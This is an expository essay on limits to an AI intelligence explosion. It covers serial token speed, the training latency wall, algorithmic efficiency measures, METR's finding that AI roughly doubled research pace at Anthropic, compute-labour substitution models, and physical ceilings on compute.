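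An H100 chip reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. If a model has 31 billion parameters of one byte each, reading them all takes about 9 milliseconds, so one chip that reads them all for each token can produce at most about 108 tokens per second for a single user. Spreading the parameters over many chips gives each chip less to read. More hardware can therefore speed up even a strictly serial chain of steps, because each step contains a lot of parallel work.

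The fastest systems of 2026 use this method and keep the parameters in small, fast memory on the processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second from Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system running Google's Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model. That was about four times as fast as the next-fastest service for the same model, but the Nvidia system handled only one request at a time, while the others were serving many customers. Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens per second. Each chip holds only about 500 megabytes, so this model needs about 62 chips, and a much larger one could need more than a thousand.

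Larger models are slower, but they can still run fast. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second from Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on Cerebras's wafer-sized processors. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Cerebras запустила трильйонну AI-модель Kimi K2.6 із частотою 1000 токенів на секунду* reports that this was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest service using graphics processors. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, gives up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading models, also on Cerebras hardware. That is 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5. For comparison, a person speaks about three tokens per second.

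These gains came mainly from moving data shorter distances and less often, not from a faster clock. At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 0.29 milliseconds, during which even a 1-gigahertz chip completes 290,000 cycles. Designers can probably keep reducing the time per token for a while at today's clock speeds.

Developers can also shorten the chain itself. A small model can predict the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all at once, which saves time whenever the predictions are right. Other models don't generate tokens strictly in order. Inception Labs designed Mercury 2 to draft many tokens together and then refine them over several rounds. In July 2026 it was the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, at 939 tokens per second. It wasn't among the most capable, so it isn't clear how much quality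 this approach loses.

### Many copies

Serial speed doesn't limit how many users a model can serve. A chip can read the parameters once and apply them to many conversations, and a company can add chips for more users. Copies of the model can also divide up a large project, such as a program with hundreds of separate components.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A chain of reasoning a million tokens long takes about four hours at 68 tokens per second, or 22 minutes at 750. Running a thousand copies of the model can't finish that chain any sooner, because each token depends on the ones before it.

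But copies can try a thousand different chains. If one attempt has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 500 have more than a 99 percent chance. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as it can for some mathematical proofs, but badly where nobody can tell which of 500 answers is right or where every copy makes the same mistake. If the chance of success is zero, as with Vinge's dog, more copies don't help.

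### The latency wall

Training also has a serial part, because each step starts from the result of the last. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how large a training run could be if it had to finish within three months. Latency is the delay before a result is available, and the authors called the maximum a "latency wall", because beyond it extra chips don't help. Their calculation, with rounded figures, goes like this:

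1. One matrix multiplication, including the exchange of results between chips, takes at least about 9 microseconds, however small it is.
2. Each training step goes forwards and then backwards through 100 layers, with two multiplications per layer in each direction. It therefore takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months is long enough for about 2.2 billion such steps.
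4. If each step uses a batch of 4 million tokens, the model can learn from about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
5. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The largest training run at the time had used about 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute kept growing 4.2-fold each year, developers would reach the wall in about eight and a half years, or around 2033. Much earlier, above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, H100 chips would start to spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. Adding chips would still speed up training, but less efficiently.

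The obvious way past the wall is a larger batch, which lets the model learn from more text in each step. But a step is only useful if it changes the model in the right direction, and once a batch is large enough to show that direction clearly, more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a formula for how much one step improves the model:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + c/b)

Here b is the batch size and c is the "critical batch size", at which a step achieves half the maximum improvement. A batch ten times as large as c achieves 91 percent of the maximum, so the developer processes ten times as much text per step as with a batch of size c, for only 1.8 times the improvement.

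The critical batch size grows as models get better, because the remaining errors are subtler and it takes more text to detect them. The wall at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP assumes that batch size rises at about the same rate as the number of layers. If batches could grow much faster, as the developers of one Chinese model reported, the wall could be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A training run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year, so serial speed would no longer be the limiting factor.

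Later evidence suggests that the original estimate of the wall was too low. In 2025, Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data, which is faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cautious assumption but slower than their optimistic one. The wall is also inversely proportional to the square of the delay, so cutting the delay from 9 microseconds to 0.9 would raise the wall a hundredfold, to about 2 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that was about as far as existing technology could go. Hardware has since improved, and signals pass between chips in Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX in 0.35 microseconds, according to Tom's Hardware. However, Nvidia built that system to run models, not to train them. Signals in a huge training cluster have further to travel, and even at the speed of light the trip would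 take up part of the 0.9 microseconds.

Clock speed has little to do with the wall. Nine microseconds is about 18,000 cycles of a 2-gigahertz clock, and most of that time is spent starting the operation and passing data. The nine-microsecond figure also allows a fairer comparison with the brain than clock speed does, because a neuron combines thousands of inputs in each step. On that basis, electronic networks are about 550 times as fast as neurons, rather than a million times.

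### Shorter generations

Training takes up part of the generation time, and the largest possible run shrinks with the square of the time available for it. If a run had to finish in one day, latency would limit it to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still nearly 30 times the largest run of 2024. If it had to finish in an hour, the limit would be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Today the number of chips is a tighter limit than latency. Even at its peak rate, the Colossus 2 data centre could perform only about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a day, roughly a twentieth of what latency would allow. For training runs of a day or more, a company that wants shorter generations therefore needs more chips before it needs faster ones.

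That calculation applies to training on text that already exists. Developers also train models by letting them attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever worked, and each training step then has to wait for the model to generate its attempts. If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, each step takes about 17 minutes, and fewer than 8,000 steps fit in three months instead of two billion. Larger batches add attempts but don't make any single attempt shorter. Developers can update the model before the slowest attempts finish, but it then learns partly from the work of an older version. Faster token generation would shorten the wait, so a limit on serial speed would probably slow today's AI development most in this kind of training.

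## Can intelligence keep growing on fixed hardware?

A developer who can't get faster chips or more of them can still look for better algorithms. According to premise 3, better algorithms would not be enough to keep intelligence growing. The large improvement in algorithms in recent years seems to contradict this, but nearly all of it happened while developers were also adding hardware very quickly, so nobody has yet seen what AI research would achieve without new hardware.

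### How researchers measure better algorithms

The simplest method is to fix a target and track how much compute it takes to reach it over time. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, also fixes the hardware. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as they can. Training took 45 minutes in mid-2024, and a year later the record was under three minutes. AI agents now contribute to the contest, and METR's *Notes* include a study that separates their contributions from those of people.

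Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied the same idea to image recognition in 2020. By 2019, developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, with 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 72 percent a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year.

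A fixed target stops being useful once every new model reaches it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues therefore placed models and benchmarks on a common scale, with a technique that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

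where α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. As hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains, the method works even if no model has taken every test.

Ho and colleagues then compared how much training compute models of equal capability had needed at different dates. They estimated that efficiency rose about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year should take about 10²⁵ next year. Training compute has also grown about fivefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives about 30-fold annual growth in effective compute, with algorithms supplying slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

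### Gains that depend on scale

If hardware stopped growing, the sixfold gain might shrink, because some algorithms help more when there is more compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate from Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of those years on small models, added others from the literature, and could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the older design grows with the size of the training run.

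For example, suppose a new method needs C^0.9 operations to match what an old one does with C. The new method is 100 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 316 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the largest training runs grow from one size to the other over several years, researchers will find that efficiency has tripled, even though nobody has improved the method. That part of the measured progress would not occur on fixed hardware.

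Some efficiency gains also look larger than they are because they leave out compute that a developer used elsewhere. A small model can learn from a large model's answers, and it then seems to need very little compute for its ability because the compute used to train the large model isn't counted. The speedrun avoids most of these problems, but its model is tiny, and methods that save time on a tiny model don't always help a large one.

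### More capability from the same pretraining

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that separate two sources of AI progress, pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, and the model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own attempts at tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on AI progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't measure anything that reinforcement learning adds.

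His comparison uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that came out of the work by Ho and colleagues. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text much better than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o but predicts text barely better. Scores also rose across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 130 to 133 to 140, with nearly the same prediction loss.

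These improvements took compute, though, because reinforcement learning uses it and reasoning models write far more tokens before they answer. So the table is good evidence that capability can rise without better pretraining, but weaker evidence that it can rise without more compute. Better pretraining also still matters. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. Ord has suggested that this pattern could be an artefact of the measurement.

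Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that were the most capable available. The largest training run of 2024 was already about that size. He wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high and that recent gains in capability had come mainly from better algorithms. The figure of fivefold growth a year relies on public estimates, so it may be too high for Anthropic. If it is, algorithms contributed even more to those gains. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish concludes that progress could keep accelerating even if training runs hardly grow, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

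Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train a modest final model after using far more compute on experiments, so a small training run doesn't show that its developer could have managed with little hardware. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research compute in 2024, and only a minority of that went to the final training runs of models it released.

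### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

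METR compared how fast the capability scores of Anthropic's models grew before and after October 2025. The later growth was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models affected this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and an earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7. After also considering the rest of the evidence, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its staff.

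METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This doesn't mean the hardware was fixed, because compute may have kept growing at its old rate, and compute for experiments is separate from compute for training.

If effective compute used to grow 30-fold a year and capability rises with its logarithm, doubling the pace of progress requires roughly 30 × 30 = 900-fold annual growth. With training compute still growing fivefold a year, algorithms would have to improve efficiency about 180-fold a year instead of sixfold. The 30-fold figure describes the industry and may not fit Anthropic, and a benchmark scale may not track effective compute this closely. Still, if progress sped up while hardware contributed no more than before, software must have contributed much more.

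METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough and very uncertain estimate as 80 percent, and other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. People still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

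The amount of code being written also provides indirect evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's total output. For instance, if coding makes up half of research and the gains combine in the simplest way, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa's argument relies on the large assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

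METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would significantly hold back progress in the following 12 months. Its staff changed their minds several times as more detailed information arrived, and they weren't confident in their final view. Outsiders can't check that view because Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information from the published version, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

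In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI systems that fully run their own improvement less than a year away, though he allows that a bottleneck could get in the way. He notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks, among other material, so his readers have no good way to judge how likely such a bottleneck is.

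The measured doubling could be too high or too low. The capability score favours tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved most, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. The industry as a whole was already progressing quickly in that earlier period. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best capability score nearly doubled around April 2024, and its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models. But METR thought some growth rates had risen further in the most recent months. If so, its average over the year understates the current pace.

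### A formula for the bottleneck

Better AI supplies more research labour, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. How much extra labour helps depends on how well it can replace compute, and economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is the compute available for research, L is research labour by people and AI systems, and a is the weight on compute. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of either limits how much the other can add to output.

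If a = 0.5 and K = L = 1, then Y = 1. If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y can rise no higher than 0.5^(1/ρ). This limit is 2 at ρ = −1 and 16 at ρ = −0.25.

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
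| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No maximum |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No maximum |

When ρ is near zero, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the predicted maximum. At ρ = −0.1 the maximum is 1,024, so someone who estimated −0.1 when the true value was −0.25 would predict a maximum 64 times too high. The maximum also depends on the weight a. At ρ = −0.25, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the maximum from 16 to 256.

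The formula treats labour and compute as separate supplies, but on fixed hardware, chips running AI researchers cannot also run experiments. Unless AI labour takes chips from experiments, it can grow only through better algorithms, as in Ord's model. These algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which amounts to an increase in K without more chips.

### Why the estimates disagree

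Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. A company that wants the most research for its money uses more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries. If the relative price of compute halves and the company doubles its compute per researcher, σ is 1. If the company quadruples its compute per researcher, σ is 2, and if it changes nothing, σ is 0.

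In their basic model, compute and labour were strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute need not stop an intelligence explosion. In a second model, they assumed that research depends on experiments close to the size of the largest models. This gave a σ of about 0, the top row of the table, where extra labour achieves nothing.

Both results come from the same companies and years, but they differ in what counts as compute. Suppose a company's research compute grows fivefold, and so does the compute needed to train its largest model. The company can run five times as many experiments of last year's size, but no more experiments at the size of its largest model. Its research compute has therefore grown fivefold in the basic model but not at all in the other.

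Small experiments are useful but probably can't fully replace large ones. Developers routinely use small training runs to predict how large ones will turn out. But the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so a laboratory limited to small runs would have underestimated it. Whitfill and Wu had poor data on research compute and wages, and their sample was small, covering four companies over ten years. They hoped to run randomised trials to measure how much less researchers achieve when given less compute.

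Later papers have mostly broken the problem into parts instead of producing a better estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. A shortage of any of these, or of people to do the work that AI can't, can weaken the link between more capable AI and faster algorithmic progress.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines this last shortage and distinguishes two kinds of technical progress. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the research tasks that AI can already handle, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper's model treats the tasks as complements. In the extreme case, where every project needs them in fixed proportion, Amdahl's law applies. If a tenth of the work requires people, output can rise at most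 tenfold, and a hundredfold rise requires AI to take over nine-tenths of that human work. By design, the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it doesn't show whether those would stop growth first.

### Software-driven growth and its critics

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg set out an early case for sudden growth through software in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). They considered what would happen if computers became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone discovered how to program it. They argued that slow progress in software, which many people took as a reason to expect gradual change, could make the change more abrupt, because hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Once someone wrote the program, existing computers could run a vast number of copies, which could all work on better AI.

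Their scenario fits running AI systems better than developing them. If one H100 could run one AI researcher, the Colossus 2 data centre could run 1.5 million as soon as the software existed. But today's developers already use as much compute as they can afford to search for better software, so they have no idle hardware and would have to divide their chips between the AI researchers and other experiments.

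Tom Davidson has given the most detailed answer to the compute objection. In a 2025 article for Forethought, he pointed out that most estimates of ρ come from ordinary industries, in which the amounts of labour and capital changed only modestly, so applying them to a millionfold increase in labour is a huge extrapolation. Abundant AI researchers could also make better use of scarce compute by planning each experiment more carefully, finding bugs before it starts, stopping it as soon as the result is clear and learning more from small runs. Some kinds of progress, such as better tools for AI agents, need few large experiments, and one route without a bottleneck might be enough for intelligence to keep growing.

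Davidson also noted that the largest training runs have grown about as fast as total research compute. Companies have therefore not been able to run many more experiments at that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is probably his best evidence against the second model of Whitfill and Wu. But the number of smaller experiments rose enormously over the same period, along with the number of researchers, so it doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

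Ege Erdil, who helped calculate the latency wall, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. He regards researchers and compute as strong complements. Algorithms improved quickly while compute was growing by orders of magnitude, so we can't infer from this how quickly they would have improved without that growth. In November 2026 Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, also stressed that compute for experiments is scarce.

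Scarce compute reduces the benefit of extra researchers more than that of better ones. If a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, a million extra ideas add little. But if one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, and better researchers choose experiments well enough to raise that to one in five, the same compute produces four times as many improvements. In the CES formula, this gain can count as extra labour or as extra compute. If it counts as compute, even a σ of 0 wouldn't prevent growth. The dispute is therefore partly about how much judgement can replace testing, and nobody has measured that for researchers more capable than humans.

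METR's result is consistent with several answers to whether labour can make up for compute, even though progress nearly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Suppose that extra labour explains the whole 1.9-fold increase, that progress is proportional to research output, and that a is 0.5. If ρ is 0, Anthropic's effective research labour must have grown 3.6-fold. If ρ is −0.25, it must have grown about fourfold, and if ρ is −1, about 19-fold. Staff reported less than a 19-fold increase even in their most enthusiastic polls, but a slightly higher value of a would lower the required growth.

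At ρ = −1, Anthropic would already have 95 percent of the speed that extra labour could ever give it, whereas at ρ = 0, each further quadrupling of labour would double the pace again. To tell these readings apart, METR would need a reliable figure for how much more research labour Anthropic effectively has, and the self-reports are far too weak to provide one.

### Growth behind a bottleneck

Even if the sceptics are right about compute, the result is a limit on the rate of research. With fixed compute and a σ of 0, research output stays where it is, but researchers still make discoveries every year. How far those discoveries take them depends on how quickly further ones get harder. If A is the efficiency of the algorithms, Y is research output relative to today's, and g is today's growth rate, a simple model gives

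A = (1 + βgYt)^(1/β)

after t years. As in Ord's equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms also doubles the research needed for the next 10 percent gain.

Sixfold growth a year corresponds to a g of about 1.8. The table shows the total efficiency gain after ten years on fixed hardware if growth starts at that pace.

| | Research output stays the same | Research output rises to 16 times today's |
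|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder quickly (β = 1) | 19-fold | About 290-fold |
| Ideas get harder more slowly (β = 0.5) | About 100-fold | About 21,000-fold |

Growth slows from the start in all four cases, so none of them is a singularity. If efficiency kept rising sixfold every year, it would rise 60-million-fold over the decade. In the last case, developers could still train a given system with about one-twenty-thousandth of the compute it needs today, provided that algorithms have that much room left to improve. That gain is larger than Moore's law would give in 28 years, and it would require no new chips.

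## How far away are the limits that would bind?

Premise 4, that the cap is too low for a runaway, depends on how high the cap is. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated its height for Forethought in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (February 2025). They measured the remaining room for progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute, so three orders mean a thousandfold gain. They call their work a rough research note and have limited confidence in the result.

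| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 13 |
| Better chips of the current kind | About 2 |
| Better chips up to the Landauer limit | About 6, including those 2 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, with all the energy the Sun emits | About 9 more |

The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Software alone would give 13 orders of magnitude, software and chip technology together would give 19, and all three sources would give 24 on Earth or 33 with the Sun's entire energy output. The estimate leaves out regulation and other human constraints. Diminishing returns could also slow progress long before any of these limits.

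### Conventional chips

The 2 for current chips comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the standard silicon technology, and they estimated how many operations per joule it could ever deliver. Nearly all the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = QN + CLNV²

Here Q is the energy of one transistor switch, N is the number of switches per operation, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the length of wire charged with each switch, and V is the supply voltage.

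None of these quantities has a known minimum, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch in any cycle, so the lowest N is 30. The highest is 3,000, to allow for control circuits. The voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.6 and 0.1 volts. With every quantity in the middle of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Sampling across the full ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule.

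A multiplier's energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the same limit is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule for 16-bit numbers. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. This estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. The limit doesn't apply to reversible, analogue or optical chips, or to chips that compute inside their memory.

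Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, shows how much of that room is left. According to Nvidia's data sheet of June 2026, it performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. This is the "dense" rate, which counts only multiplications the chip carries out. The more prominent figure of 50 × 10¹⁵ is for 4-bit numbers and includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The data sheet gives no power rating, but one of its projections assumes 1,800 watts per chip, which works out at 9.7 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule.

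| Number format | Rubin, operations per joule | Limit for conventional chips | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130-fold |
| 8-bit | 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120-fold |
| 4-bit | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240-fold |

The remaining room is therefore slightly more than two orders of magnitude. Rubin may use more power than assumed here. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites an unofficial figure of 2,300 watts, and Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip including the data centre's other power use. Either figure would increase the remaining room by less than 50%.

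At the recent pace of 30 to 40 percent a year, a 130-fold improvement would take 15 to 19 years, or 10 to 25 if the limit is five times lower or higher. Critics who say processors will stop improving therefore have a good case if they mean the energy efficiency of conventional silicon.

### Down to the Landauer limit

Davidson and colleagues estimated a limit for chips of any kind from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it erases at least 8 bits. They rounded this up to 10 to cover intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They put current chips at about 10¹³. That was too high for 8-bit arithmetic in early 2025, when an H100 reached about 2.8 × 10¹², but Rubin now reaches it. Rubin is still 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit on operations per joule.

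Ten erasures is a very low number, because ordinary circuits lose information at almost every gate. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe has 28 gates and adders. An 8-bit version would have about 120, and would erase about 120 bits per multiplication if each lost roughly one. Each switch must also use 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum energy for the transistor to hold its bit reliably. These corrections remove two to three of the 6.5 orders of magnitude, which leaves about four. Getting all 6.5 would require circuits that are reversible inside each operation, and fully reversible computers could in principle go further.

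### Software

The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Davidson and colleagues reached it in five steps:

1. A person learns everything they know with about 10²⁴ operations. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 30 years to do that many.
2. GPT-6 uses 10²⁹ operations in training, if it exceeds GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.
3. If its operations are as useful as the brain's, GPT-6 learns 5 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person.
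4. The best possible algorithms would be 4 to 12 orders more efficient than the brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, the material they learn from could be much better, and evolution designed the brain by blind search.
5. The total is 9 to 17 orders, with a midpoint of 13.

Step 2 has turned out to be far too high. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶, many far below it, according to IT之家. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 isn't public, but Epoch AI expected it to be higher than GPT-4.5's in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. It can't be anywhere near 10²⁹, because Colossus 2 would need more than two years at its peak 16-bit rate to perform that many operations, and real training runs achieve well under half the peak.

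With 10²⁶ in step 2, today's models are only 2 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, and the total falls to between 6 and 14, with a midpoint of 10. Developers are then closer to the ceiling than the original estimate assumed, but the ceiling itself stays where it was, because the least compute that could produce a human-level mind hasn't changed. The comparison also treats today's models as equal to an educated adult. The further they fall short of one, the larger the gap in step 3.

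Step 4 is harder to check because its range spans a factor of 100 million and comes from judgement rather than measurement. Even if such algorithms exist, people may never find them. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, as it has recently, a gain of 10 orders of magnitude would take about 13 years.

### Energy for more chips

In early 2025, AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. Davidson and colleagues supposed that this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, a little over 5 orders of magnitude.

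The 3,000-fold increase would raise the electricity supply from today's 3.5 terawatts to about 10,000 terawatts. Solar panels yield around 40 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, so they would have to cover 260 million square kilometres, or half the planet's surface, including oceans. With a hundredth of that area, production could grow by more than three orders of magnitude.

Power from space is even further off. The essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* notes that a data centre in orbit needs the same chips and panels as one on the ground, plus a launch at about 3,000 dollars per kilogram. It estimates that launch costs would have to fall to about 35 dollars per kilogram before the extra sunlight was worth the expense. Space may become attractive once cheap land on Earth runs out, but the nearer limits would begin to matter long before then.

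By a deliberately low estimate that leaves out the exotic possibilities, effective compute would still grow by nearly 10 orders of magnitude if software improved by 6 orders, conventional chips improved by 2, and AI's share of today's electricity rose to 30 percent, which adds about 1.6. At the recent rate of 30-fold a year, that growth would take about six and a half years, roughly the time from GPT-3 in 2020 to the end of 2026. Nobody knows how much more intelligent another such increase would make machines, but a defender of premise 4 has to argue that it would leave them not far above people.

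### The limits measured in brains

These ceilings can also be measured in human brains' worth of computing. The result depends on how much computing a brain does, and estimates of that vary enormously. In a 2020 review, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith gave a best guess of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and he thought it unlikely that a machine would need more than 10²¹ to match a brain. Estimates based on the number of synapses and how often they fire mostly fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷.

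The brain runs on about 20 watts, so the Landauer limit also restricts how fast it can compute. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, or 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 10 erasures each. A brain could reach 10²¹ operations per second only if its neurons used close to the minimum possible energy per erasure or computed partly reversibly, so its actual rate is probably much lower.

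| Operations per second in one brain | Brains' worth in a 100-megawatt Rubin data centre | Brains' worth in 30% of today's electricity, with chips at the conventional limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 70 million | 120 trillion |
| 10¹⁵ | 700,000 | 1.2 trillion |
| 10¹⁷ | 7,000 | 12 billion |
| 10²¹ | Less than one | 1.2 million |

The table assumes that software could use each operation as well as the brain does, and it ignores memory. On the best guess, conventional chips and existing power stations could support about 150 times as many artificial minds as there are people. Only the highest figure puts the ceiling near the human level, and even then there would be more than a million minds.

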